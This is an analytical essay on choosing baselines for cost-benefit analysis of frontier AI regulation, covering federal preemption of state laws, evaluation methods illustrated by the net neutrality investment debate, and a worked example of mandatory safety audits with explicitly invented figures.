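Bullock argues that the federal provisions would add more to the three state laws than is commonly thought. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for published frameworks and revoke the licences of poor auditors. The federal government would also start building expertise that it may later need quickly. Bullock admits that these benefits depend on the department doing its job well, and that the commerce secretary has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

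Bullock weighs these benefits against the loss of state laws. The draft would override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and Bullock expects courts to decide which laws qualify by looking at their practical effect. The Supreme Court did this when California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. It treated the ban as regulating slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. On this reading, the draft would also override Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps several states' laws on chatbots for children.

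Bullock is more worried about laws that nobody has written yet. As models become more dangerous, states would probably pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026. Bullock also fears that the draft would keep a 2026 framework in place for longer than its three years, because passing AI laws is much harder for Congress than for the states. So in the baseline, state law keeps getting stronger.

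An analyst who followed the EPA's guidance would exclude laws not yet written from the main baseline. The draft would then look good, since it would replace three fairly light state laws with a stronger federal one. But this baseline assumes that states would pass nothing important for three years, even though three of them passed frontier AI laws within about a year. That assumption is particularly poor for judging preemption, which exists largely to stop future laws.

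The better approach is to ask how likely stronger state laws would have to be for Bullock to be right. Suppose the draft would prevent six incidents a year from 2027 to 2029, or 18 in total. Existing state laws prevent two a year, or six in total. Let *p* be the chance that states pass much stronger laws, which from 2028 would prevent ten incidents a year instead of two. The expected number prevented without the draft is 6 + 16*p*, and the two options are equal when

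*6 + 16p = 18, so p = 0.75*

With these numbers, the draft does more good than harm unless the chance of much stronger state laws is above 75%. If those laws would take effect in 2027, the threshold falls to 50%.

### The reply from supporters of preemption

Supporters of preemption mainly object to a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte says a national law would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The three states' transparency requirements are nearly identical, so this argument is weak as a description of current frontier AI law. It is stronger as a forecast, because if states go on to pass many ambitious laws, as Bullock expects, those laws will probably differ more and cost more to comply with. A baseline that includes the benefits of those future laws should therefore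 include their costs too.

A better reply draws on Bullock's own point that Illinois has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity to run a complex audit programme. Other states would presumably have similar trouble enforcing ambitious laws. If the stronger state laws in the example prevented only six incidents a year instead of ten, the total prevented without the draft would be at most 14, and the draft would be better even if states were certain to act.

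Bullock would presumably answer that imperfect state laws are still better than a federal law that Congress never improves. Whether that is true depends on what happens after 2029, when the draft's preemption would have expired unless Congress extended it.

Bullock's objection seems persuasive against the draft's broad preemption but much less so against a narrow version. Bullock calls it "a very reasonable compromise" to give up state transparency, audit and incident reporting laws in exchange for federal ones. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, because its preemption clause covers only those subjects and it explicitly protects state laws on children's safety and on the use of AI. A state law that directly required a particular safeguard might survive too.

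The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, though, so states' lost opportunities would add up for longer. If the example runs for six years instead of three and Congress never strengthens the federal law, the break-even chance falls from 75% to 60%. An analyst comparing the two proposals therefore has to weigh how many laws each would override against how long it would override them.

### How states respond when federal rules disappear

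States can also act after the federal government withdraws. The EPA allowed for this by using several baselines when it analyzed the 2019 repeal of the federal waters rule. In a state that kept the old standard, the repeal neither saved companies money nor harmed the environment.

A state law that already existed belongs in both the baseline and the projection with the repeal, while a state's reaction to the repeal belongs only in the projection with the repeal. The EPA makes a similar distinction elsewhere, telling analysts to consider what states would do without federal action and how the federal action might change their response. Mixing these up matters little if the final subtraction is right, but it makes the analysis hard to follow.

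Each state's decision about water mainly affects its own rivers and wetlands, so the repeal's effect grows fairly steadily with the number of states that drop the standard. Frontier AI is different because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If Congress repealed a federal testing law and California imposed the same tests, developers would probably still test the model used in every state.

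Suppose the federal law costs $60 million a year and prevents $90 million of harm. If no state replaces it, repeal saves $60 million and allows $90 million of harm, a net loss of $30 million. If one large state replaces it in full, the savings and the added harm are both close to zero. An average based on how many states would act could match neither outcome. If Congress repealed the testing requirement but kept the preemption clause, no state could replace it.

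### The June export-control order

A baseline with no new AI statute can still include government action. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. Bullock explains that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. CSIS says the order also covered Mythos, the company's restricted cybersecurity model. At the time, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and the government had no licensing system for such models.

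Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. But the June order showed that the government was willing to stop a model when it was worried enough. Bullock thinks that without legislation, the government will keep handling dangerous models in a haphazard and legally doubtful way.

This changes the estimated effect of the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

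Suppose developers would release four dangerous models over several years, along with many harmless ones.

| Government powers | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 |
| Improvised orders under existing law | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency powers under a new statute | 3 | 1 |

Compared with no action, the statute stops three dangerous models but makes one mistake. It stops one additional dangerous model and makes one fewer mistake than improvised orders would. An analyst who assumed that the government would otherwise do nothing would overstate the statute's safety benefit and conclude that it adds a mistake, when it actually reduces the number of mistakes.

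One order is weak evidence of how often the government would intervene, so an analyst should test a range of rates. The government might intervene more often if Congress rejected a bill and officials saw no other way to act. The baseline should also include the voluntary testing programme that the White House set up in June, for as long as companies are likely to take part.

### Savings from duties that have not begun

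The baseline for evaluating a delay to an AI law is the original schedule, as with the American delay to automatic braking. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these duties were to apply from August 2026, and the proposal would have delayed them by up to 16 months. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, so the delay mattered more to companies that build products on those models.

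Nobody was yet subject to the high-risk duties when the Commission made its proposal, so a delay would save almost nothing compared with conditions at the time. It would produce savings only compared with the original schedule, under which companies would soon have had to comply.

Even then, it is easy to count too much. Consider a company that expects to spend €6 million preparing for the duties and €3 million a year complying with them. By the time a 16-month delay becomes law, it has already spent €4 million on preparation. The delay saves it €4 million in yearly costs:

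*3 × 16 ÷ 12 = 4*

The company cannot recover the €4 million it has already spent, and it still has to spend the other €2 million later. Counting all the preparation as a saving would raise the total to €10 million, two and a half times the right figure.

The same baseline also includes the protection people would lose. If the duties would have prevented €4.5 million of harm a year, a 16-month delay gives up €6 million of protection to save €4 million. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. If so, complying on time would have cost more and protected people less than lawmakers had expected, and the baseline should include both changes.

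## Measuring effects after a policy has begun

Once a policy is in force, the European Commission lets its evaluators compare the result with the situation before the policy started, with the no-change scenario that officials projected beforehand, or with the result that officials expected to achieve. Suppose there were 10 serious incidents in the year before a law, and officials projected 18 a year without it and 12 with it. If the actual number is 14, that is 4 more than before the law, 4 fewer than projected without it, and 2 more than projected with it.

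| Point of comparison | Incidents | Result under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Situation before the law | 10 | 4 more |
| Projection without the law | 18 | 4 fewer |
| Expected result with the law | 12 | 2 more |

Comparing outcomes with conditions before the law shows whether conditions improved, and comparing them with the law's goals shows whether it met those goals. Only a comparison with a projection of what would have happened without the law estimates the law's effect, and that estimate is only as good as the projection. Evaluators therefore usually prefer to estimate the counterfactual from newer data.

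### Three ways to estimate the counterfactual

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that the policy covers with the change in a group that it doesn't cover:

*effect = (covered group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)*

If incidents fall from 20 to 14 at covered companies and from 10 to 8 at other companies, the estimated effect is four fewer incidents:

*(14 − 20) − (8 − 10) = −4*

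This assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Evaluators can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, but not whether they would have stayed parallel after the policy began. They also have to decide whether "parallel" means the same change in the number of incidents or the same percentage change. The other companies' incidents fell by two, or 20%. If the covered companies' incidents would also have fallen by 20% without the policy, they would have had 16, and the effect is only two incidents.

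Synthetic control is useful when a policy covers a single country or state. The evaluator builds a weighted average of other places, choosing weights that make the average match the covered place as closely as possible in the years before the policy:

*effect = outcome in the covered place − weighted average of outcomes elsewhere*

Suppose one state had 10 incidents a year before its law, while two other states had 6 and 14. An equal mix of the two matches it. Afterwards the state has 9 incidents and the others have 8 and 18, so the estimated effect is again four fewer:

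*9 − (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 18) = −4*

The method assumes that the mix of other places would have kept matching the state without the law, and that the law didn't affect those places. The European Commission cites a study that used the method to estimate what member countries' incomes would have been if they had not joined the EU.

An interrupted time series needs no comparison group. The evaluator fits a trend to the period before the policy and looks for a break when the policy starts:

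*outcome = a + b × time + c × (1 once the policy has started, otherwise 0) + d × time since the start*

Here *c* is the immediate jump and *d* is the change in the slope. If incidents were 10, 12, 14 and 16 in the four quarters before a law, the trend predicts 18 in the next quarter. If there are 15, the immediate effect is three fewer:

*15 − 18 = −3*

The evaluator has to assume that the old trend would have continued without the policy and that nothing else changed at the same time. The European Commission describes a closely related method and warns that the hardest part is attributing the break in the trend to one policy.

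Regulations often cover every company in an industry, which leaves no comparison group. Evaluators can instead compare companies that the rule reached at different times or affected to different degrees. When the EU made public authorities pay their bills faster, for example, researchers compared industries that sold a lot to the government with industries that sold little.

### Fifteen years of argument over net neutrality

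Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, without blocking or slowing some of it or charging for priority. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, adopted net neutrality rules in December 2010, and a court threw them out in January 2014. In 2015 the FCC adopted stronger rules by classifying broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which allows it to regulate companies much like utilities. It voted to repeal these rules in December 2017 and to restore them in April 2024. Each time, people argued about whether the rules made providers invest less in their networks.

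Much of the evidence compared spending before and after the 2015 order. Free Press, a group that supports the rules, found that publicly traded providers spent 5.3% more in the two years after the order than in the two years before it. The R Street Institute's *Net neutrality’s effect on investment* argues that this rise becomes a fall after adjusting for inflation. InsideSources reported that spending was 5.6% lower in 2016 than in 2014. An industry association put investment at $78.0 billion in 2014, $74.8 billion in 2016 and $76.3 billion in 2017, which is a fall of 4% from 2014 to 2016 but a rise of 2% from 2016 to 2017.

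None of these figures includes a counterfactual. The Benton Institute's *Reclassification and Investment* summarises a reply to Free Press in which the economist George Ford made this objection.

*In Response to the FCC…* (Ford, 2024) defends a series of studies that estimate a counterfactual. Ford, who works for a think tank and opposes Title II, compared telecoms investment with investment in five other industries from 1980 to 2016. Ford counted every year after 2010 as affected, because the threat of Title II began around then, and found that investment was about 20% lower than it would otherwise have been. In 2024, after government statisticians had revised the investment data, FCC staff repeated the analysis and estimated a reduction of only 6%, with a margin of error from a 19% fall to a 10% rise.

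Ford replied that the five industries no longer tracked telecoms in the revised data. When Ford tested a false start date of 2007, before there was any regulation, the FCC's version showed an "effect". Ford then chose five new industries and found a reduction of 17%. A version of synthetic control, which leaves the researcher less freedom to choose the comparison, gave a reduction of 13%.

In *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate*, Hooton also used difference-in-differences but found no effect. Hooton compared telecoms companies with all other companies, using quarterly filings from 2009 to 2018, and tested the 2010 and 2015 orders separately. To capture new decisions instead of old ones, Hooton counted spending that companies had committed to but not yet paid for.

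| Study | Start of the effect | Comparison | Estimated effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Press | 2015 | None | No estimate, though spending rose 5.3% |
| Ford, original data | After 2010 | Five industries | 20% lower |
| FCC staff, revised data | After 2010 | The same five industries | 6% lower, but possibly zero |
| Ford, revised data | After 2010 | Five new industries | 17% lower |
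| Hooton | December 2010 or April 2015 | All other companies | None found |

Timing could explain some of this disagreement. If the threat of regulation had cut investment by 20% from 2011 onwards, a comparison of the years just before and after the 2015 order would find no effect, because investment would have been equally low in both periods. But Hooton also found no effect from the 2010 order, although that test had only two years of earlier data, which began during a recession. The study had just 270 observations of telecoms companies, about seven a quarter, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

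Ford's estimates have a different problem. When Ford extended the data to 2022, the estimated average reduction in investment since 2010 grew from 17% to 24%. This implies that investment was about 30% below the counterfactual from 2017 to 2022, even though the FCC repealed the rules at the start of that period. Ford argues that investors knew the rules could return after any election. That is possible, but it is at least as likely that something else held telecoms back relative to the comparison industries. The evidence doesn't justify a confident estimate in either direction.

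The FCC was nevertheless fairly confident at first. In 2015 it concluded that Title II would "not have a negative impact on investment", partly because telecoms investment had grown under Title II between 1996 and 2005. American Action Forum's *The Real History of Title II and Investment* (2015) points out that this period included the dotcom boom, which the FCC didn't mention. In 2017, under new leadership, the FCC found that the repeal was "likely to increase ISP investment and output", according to Truth on the Market's *An Inconvenient Truth* (2023), and it relied partly on Ford's work. In 2024, after another change of leadership, the FCC's draft order called the effect uncertain and gave Ford's 2018 paper no weight.

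Courts never settled the question. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2015 rules and later upheld most of their repeal. In January 2025 another appeals court struck down the 2024 order before it took effect. The court ruled, without relying on the investment studies, that the statute did not allow the FCC to put broadband under Title II.

### Why frontier AI is harder

Researchers studying net neutrality had decades of investment data and many other industries for comparison, but frontier AI has only a handful of companies. Suppose a law covered one of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, and that company then improved more than the other eight. If the law had no effect and each company was equally likely to improve most, this would still happen one time in nine, so it would not be strong evidence that the law had an effect, however large the improvement.

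Comparing places doesn't help much, because developers release the same models almost everywhere. Suppose California's law makes a developer test its model better, which cuts incidents from 20 to 14 in both California and Texas. Difference-in-differences between the two states gives an effect of zero, although the law prevented six incidents in each.

Comparing companies can produce the opposite error. Suppose a law cuts misuse of the covered companies' models from 20 incidents to 14, but some of the criminals switch to other companies' models, where incidents rise from 10 to 14. The method gives an effect of ten fewer incidents:

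*(14 − 20) − (14 − 10) = −10*

The true reduction is two, from 30 to 28.

The starting date is also unclear, as it was for net neutrality. Companies improved their frameworks before the legal deadlines, so an evaluator who starts measuring on the day a law takes effect will count some of the law's impact as part of the "before" period. Starting earlier includes more of the impact of other laws. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's SB 53 took effect five months later, so quarterly data would have only one full quarter between them.

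A serious incident can prompt voluntary improvements and a new law at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Legislators are also most likely to act after an unusually bad year. The following year will probably be better even if the law does nothing, so an evaluator using an interrupted time series can mistake this return to normal for an effect of the law.

### What could an evaluation of SB 53 show?

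Nobody seems to have published a causal evaluation of SB 53 yet. The Future of Life Institute's grades and Bullock's criticism of xAI's thin framework come closest, but neither estimates what companies would have published without the law.

There is enough data to attempt this for the frameworks. SaferAI's scores date from 2025, before the law took effect. An earlier transparency index gives a rougher starting point. Major developers averaged 31% on it in 2024 for openness about how they reduce risks (cited in Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

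Companies that have to publish a framework under SB 53 are hard to compare with companies that don't. The duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the other companies are mostly smaller or have less capable models. Foreign developers face different laws and pressures.

A better design compares different parts of the same frameworks. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect their model weights, for instance, but not to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. An evaluator could sort SaferAI's criteria into topics the law requires and topics it doesn't, then score each company's last framework from before the governor signed the law in September 2025 and its framework from late 2026. Suppose the average score rises from 25% to 37% on the required topics and from 20% to 26% on the others. The estimated effect is six percentage points:

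*(37 − 25) − (26 − 20) = 6*

Comparing the change in topics the law requires with the change in other topics removes the effect of anything that influences a company's whole framework equally, such as a new safety team or stronger competition. It can also detect a decline that the law prevented. If the required topics stayed at 25% while the others fell from 20% to 14%, the estimated effect would be six points, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the required topics alone would show no effect.

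Suppose an evaluator does this for the five companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that have frameworks. If the law had no effect and each company was equally likely to improve more on either set of topics, all five would improve more on the required topics about 3% of the time:

*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03*

That would be reasonable evidence of an effect. If one company went the other way, the chance of a result at least that favourable would rise to 19%, and the evidence would be weak. Companies also copy one another, so five frameworks provide less information than this calculation assumes.

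Even a clear result would not separate the effect of SB 53 from that of the EU's rules, because both require companies to cover many of the same topics. Interviewing the people who revised each framework might reveal which law they were responding to, though companies have reasons to give flattering answers. Better frameworks also would not prove that the companies had become safer.

Incident reports are harder to evaluate, because developers had no duty to send them to California before 2026. The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them companies report. Suppose 20 incidents happened in 2025 and two became public, then 15 happened in 2026 and companies reported 12. Recorded incidents would have risen sixfold even though the actual number fell by a quarter.

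An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by counting, for both years, only incidents that reached the news. The OECD runs a monitor that collects such reports. But journalists now pay more attention to AI, and a state reporting system may lead to news stories. SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly, so there may be very few to count. If the average were four a year, chance alone would produce two or fewer in roughly one year out of four.

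California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish anonymised yearly summaries from January 2027. These will be more useful for comparing later years with 2026 than for measuring the effects of SB 53. They could, for example, provide a baseline for a future law that requires particular safeguards.

### Rules that produce evidence

Safeguards are much easier to evaluate if a state starts collecting data before it imposes them. In a report requested by California's governor after he vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani and colleagues recommend several policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. They describe incident reporting as a first step toward assessing the costs and benefits of regulation with data. If developers had to report incidents for two years before a testing requirement began, evaluators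 would have two years of comparable figures from before the requirement.

Two of the report's other suggestions could make those figures less useful. It recommends starting with a narrow definition of an incident and revising it as officials learn more. That makes sense for spotting new dangers, but officials would also need to keep counting under the old definition. Otherwise, the number of incidents could change only because the definition did. The report also suggests that developers who do enough testing before release might be exempt from mandatory reporting. Evaluators would then lose data on the best-tested models, and they need that data to find out whether testing works.

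*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from obtaining it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. Lawyers often advise them not to write down dangers, because the records could later appear in court. Some harms are hard to measure or have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it, so its record would have been misleading evidence of its safety.

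Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but see it as a reason to adopt the second kind sooner. They list 15 measures of the second kind and say these would cost developers far less than direct restrictions.

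Casper and colleagues criticize a 2024 article by Bommasani and others, which argued that policies requiring a strong commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. The two sides partly agree, since the California report supports several of the measures on Casper and colleagues' list. They could still disagree about which measures are cheap enough to adopt without much evidence. Regular outside risk assessments, for example, are on the list but could cost much more than filling in a registration form.

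An example shows when waiting for evidence makes sense. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year for two years. There is a 40% chance that the danger is real, in which case the safeguards prevent $150 million of harm each year. Otherwise they prevent nothing. Legislators can require the safeguards now or wait a year, by which time a reporting rule would establish whether the danger is real.

| Choice | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected net benefit |
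|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.4 × 300 − 100 | $20 million |
| Wait a year with a reporting rule | 0.4 × (150 − 50) | $40 million, minus the cost of reporting |
| Wait a year without one, then act | 0.4 × 150 − 50 | $10 million |

Waiting is the best choice if the reporting rule costs less than $20 million, but the worst if nobody collects data in the meantime. This supports Casper and colleagues' main point, because legislators who reject a reporting rule for lack of evidence will be no better informed a year later.

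But the example also assumes that half of the harm would come in the second year. If $250 million of the $300 million came in the first year, waiting for the reports would bring no net benefit, while acting now would still be worth $20 million. So legislators who fear an early catastrophe have good reason to act on forecasts, even though a reporting rule would give them better evidence later.

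## A worked example: mandatory audits of frontier developers

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that requires every large frontier developer to have an independent safety audit every year from 2028. Auditors check whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether its safeguards work, and the developer must fix the problems they find. The law overrides any state audit duty. It is simpler than the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed assessors would report on the largest developers at least every six months. An analyst wants to know whether the simpler law would be worth its cost from 2028 to 2032.

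### Estimating the inputs

An audit law involves all three types of direct compliance cost that the European Commission distinguishes: administrative costs, the cost of adjusting what a business does, and charges such as fees.

The auditor's bill can be estimated from staff time. AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes such audits, needs $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year, according to Fortune (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance and recommends the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at that level take months, while those at the lowest level take a few weeks, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Six people working for four months would cost about $0.9 million, rounded here to $1 million.

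This is higher than the US Chamber of Commerce's figure of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for an AI audit, quoted in a report by NTIA, a federal telecommunications agency. But a commercial auditor would probably charge more than a nonprofit spends on staff.

The developer also has costs. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) mentions staff interviews, managers' time and lawyers who control access to confidential documents. The example allows $1 million for these and $3 million for fixing problems.

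The government also needs an office to oversee the auditors. According to Euronews (2025), the EU charged the largest online platforms €58.2 million to cover a year of supervision under its Digital Services Act. An office that only oversees auditors should cost less, so the example uses $20 million a year. Developers pay this through fees.

With eight developers, this comes to $7.5 million each per year. A company that spends $1 billion on AI over three years, the FRONTIER Act's minimum for a large developer, would pay about 2% of its yearly AI spending. One that spends $10 billion over the same period would pay about 0.2%. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of proposed EU rules at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, so the example's costs are plausible for the biggest companies and rather high for the smallest.

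Benefits are much harder to estimate. The FRONTIER Act treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. In the example, every serious incident does exactly $1 billion of damage, and an audit removes a quarter of the developer's risk of causing one that year.

The 25% figure is a guess. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, but it comes from other industries. Auditors can also add risk because they see sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The 25% must therefore be net of any risk the auditors add.

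| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 8 every year | Invented |
| Auditor's bill | $1 million per audit | AVERI's budget, with an invented team size and duration |
| Developer's own time | $1 million per audit | Invented |
| Fixing problems | $3 million per audit | Invented |
| Federal office | $20 million a year | Invented, but below the EU's figure |
| Chance of an incident at an unaudited developer, today's models | 1% a year | Invented |
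| The same chance, capabilities on trend | 2% in 2028, rising by one point a year to 6% in 2032 | Invented |
| Risk removed by an audit | 25% | Invented |

For simplicity, the example doesn't discount later years.

### The four baselines

In the *Constant* baseline, models stay as capable as they are today, and the six companies that signed the White House accord each have one audit a year. Assuming annual audits is generous, since these companies have only agreed to hire auditors. Two other developers have no audits.

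In the *Maintained* baseline, capabilities follow the trend and the same six companies continue their audits. Some evidence suggests that audits would continue. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to outside reviews by May 2025, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI wants audits to be mandatory. But OpenAI may want a legal duty because it would bind competitors, so its support is weak evidence that it would keep paying for audits if competitors stopped.

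In the *Declining* baseline, capabilities follow the trend but companies gradually give up their audits, as they have given up some earlier promises. Five companies have audits in 2028, four in 2029, and one in 2032.

The *State audits* baseline is the same as Declining except that Illinois's audit duty is in force. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The example assumes that the duty covers seven of the eight developers and that state, voluntary and federal audits cost the same and work equally well.

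| Baseline | Audits added | Compliance cost | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | $150 million | $25 million | −$125 million |
| Maintained | 10 | $150 million | $100 million | −$50 million |
| Declining | 25 | $225 million | $275 million | $50 million |
| State audits | 5 | $125 million | $50 million | −$75 million |

In the Declining row, three developers would go unaudited in 2028 without the law. Each has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $60 million, and audits would prevent a quarter of that, or $15 million. In 2032, seven developers would go unaudited, each with a 6% chance of causing the same damage, and audits would prevent $105 million. Over the five years, audits would prevent $275 million of expected harm. The law adds 25 audits at $5 million each, and the federal office costs $100 million.

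### Why the sign changes

If capabilities follow the trend, auditing one otherwise unaudited developer for all five years costs $25 million and prevents $50 million of harm, a net benefit of $25 million. The federal office costs another $100 million, so the law breaks even if four of the eight developers would have gone unaudited throughout.

In the Maintained baseline, only two developers would have gone unaudited without the law. The audits are worth paying for, but the law also funds an office that mostly oversees audits companies would have had anyway, so the result is a net loss. In the Declining baseline, an average of five developers go unaudited without the law, and most of the lapses come late, when the risk is highest. The law then produces a net gain, and the difference comes from the assumption about whether developers keep up voluntary audits.

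Growth in capabilities improves the law's net benefit by $75 million between the Constant and Maintained baselines, which is not enough by itself to make it positive. But the net gain under Declining depends on that growth. If companies gave up their audits while models stayed as they are today, the law would have a net cost of about $163 million.

Including Illinois's law in the baseline turns the federal law's gain back into a loss. An analyst who left it out would credit the federal law with 20 audits that Illinois would have required anyway. Because Illinois's law is final, it would belong in the main baseline under the EPA's guidance, and Congress should probably start from the State audits row. The Declining row describes what happens if a court or the state legislature stops the Illinois audits before they begin.

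The result under State audits also depends on how good those audits are. If a state audit removed only 15% of a developer's risk, the federal law would improve 35 audits and add five, and its net benefit would be $65 million. The net benefit changes sign when state audits remove slightly less than 20% of the risk. An analyst should therefore examine the quality of the Illinois audits at least as closely as their number.

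The auditor's bill matters much less. Doubling it would cut the net benefit under Declining to $25 million but wouldn't change the sign in any row.

### How much risk an audit would have to remove

Since the 25% is a guess, the analyst should also calculate what it would have to be:

*break-even share = compliance cost ÷ expected harm at the newly audited developers*

The same can be done for the damage an incident causes. The $1 billion in the example is the minimum in the FRONTIER Act's definition, so the average incident would probably cause more damage.

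| Baseline | Expected harm at newly audited developers | Share of risk an audit must remove | Or damage per incident, if audits remove 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $100 million | 150%, which is impossible | $6 billion |
| Maintained | $400 million | 37.5% | $1.5 billion |
| Declining | $1,100 million | 20.5% | $0.8 billion |
| State audits | $200 million | 62.5% | $2.5 billion |

An audit could plausibly remove a fifth of a developer's risk, but a reduction of nearly two-thirds is hard to believe. If legislators think a typical incident would cost $2 billion, the law also passes under Maintained, but it still fails under State audits.

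### Three ways to choose

Suppose Congress is also considering a lighter law. Its audits take weeks instead of months, it leaves state duties in place, and it exempts developers that already have a fuller audit. Each audit costs $2 million, including repairs, and removes 10% of the risk. The federal office costs $5 million a year. These numbers and the chances in the next table are also invented. The Constant baseline gets no weight because models are clearly still improving.

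| Baseline | Chance | No law | Lighter law | Full law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 0 | −$35 million | −$125 million |
| Maintained | 30% | 0 | −$5 million | −$50 million |
| Declining | 20% | 0 | $35 million | $50 million |
| State audits | 50% | 0 | −$15 million | −$75 million |
| Weighted average | | 0 | −$2 million | −$42.5 million |
| Largest regret | | $50 million | $35 million | $125 million |

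Weighting the baselines by probability favours passing no law, because both laws have a negative average.

Reporting the baselines separately gives conditional advice. Legislators who expect the Declining baseline should pass the full law, and everyone else should pass nothing. Nobody should choose the lighter law, since it isn't the best option in any row.

Choosing the option that does least badly favours the lighter law if options are judged by regret, which is the gap between an option's result and the best result available under the same baseline. The lighter law is never more than $35 million from the best choice, whereas passing no law could forgo $50 million and the full law could turn out $125 million worse than doing nothing. Regret is the usual remedy for a problem with comparing worst scores. Because every figure is measured against its own baseline, passing no law always scores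 zero, so that comparison would favour inaction whenever a law could lose money.

The weighted average depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. Moving five percentage points of probability from State audits to Declining would put the lighter law slightly ahead of no law. The regret comparison uses no probabilities, but its result depends on which baselines are on the list. If someone added a version of Declining in which each incident does $3 billion of damage, the full law would gain $600 million and the lighter one $255 million. The full law would then have the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely the added baseline was.

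Reporting a separate result for each baseline leaves the hardest judgement to legislators, but it also shows them that they need to find out whether the Illinois audits will go ahead and whether companies will repeat their voluntary audits. Analysts should present these separate results first, as Whittington's case for several baselines also implies. An analyst who can defend a set of probabilities can then add the weighted average.

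All three methods choose from a fixed list of options, and a better option may be missing from it. Gibson and Tang suggest treating AI regulation like an investment that the government can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence arrives. Congress could pass the full law now but have it take effect in 2030 only if four or fewer developers completed an audit in 2029. Under Maintained and State audits, it would never take effect. Under Declining, it would skip the two years in which the full law loses $30 million, then gain $80 million over the next three. Apart from the small cost of counting audits, this standby law does at least as well as the other options in every row.

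It would do worse if the danger came early. If the yearly chance of an incident were already 6% in 2028, waiting two years under Declining would forgo $30 million. Companies could also buy superficial audits to stay above the trigger, so the law would have to define what counts as an audit. Auditors might not be ready either, since auditing all eight developers would take about 16 full-time specialists, and Brundage and colleagues already consider auditor capacity one of the field's urgent problems.

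### Preventing a choice of baseline for its result

An advocate of the full law could present only the Declining row, and an opponent only the Constant row, without either making an arithmetic error.

The best protection is to settle the baseline before anyone estimates the policy's effects. The agency could send a dated, written description of it to the White House office that reviews rules. This isn't a full solution, because an experienced analyst can guess which baseline will favour which result. It also helps to have different people choose the baseline and estimate the effects, and to let critics of the policy comment before the estimates are made, when they don't yet know whether a change to the baseline would help them.

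The analyst must then use the same baseline for costs and benefits. Combining the benefits under the Declining baseline with the costs under the State audits baseline would give a net benefit of $150 million, three times the highest correct figure. Combining the costs under Declining with the benefits under the Constant baseline would give a net cost of $200 million.

Publishing the assumptions lets other people catch such errors. The European Commission tells officials to document every assumption in an annex, even those copied from an earlier assessment, and to record which version of a manual they used. An opponent of the audit law could recalculate everything from the table of inputs and the number of voluntary audits in each year. Some of the evidence, such as a company's plans for future audits, will be confidential. The agency can publish totals instead, as NHTSA did with carmakers'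 production plans.

### Dates and events that force an update

A baseline fixed early can go out of date before the vote. Brundage and colleagues note the same problem with audits, whose conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Analysts could attach the same conditions to baselines.

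The FRONTIER Act already combines scheduled reviews with reports triggered by events. Officials would have to review the rules on safety frameworks at least once a year and the coverage thresholds at least every two years. Licensed assessors would have seven days to file a new report after determining that new information, new capabilities or changes to a model had invalidated an earlier finding.

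For the audit law, the analyst could commit to an update every January and another shortly before the final vote. The events could be as follows, with limits invented for this example.

| Assumption | Event that forces an update |
|---|---|
| Six developers have voluntary audits | Fewer than six complete one in 2027 |
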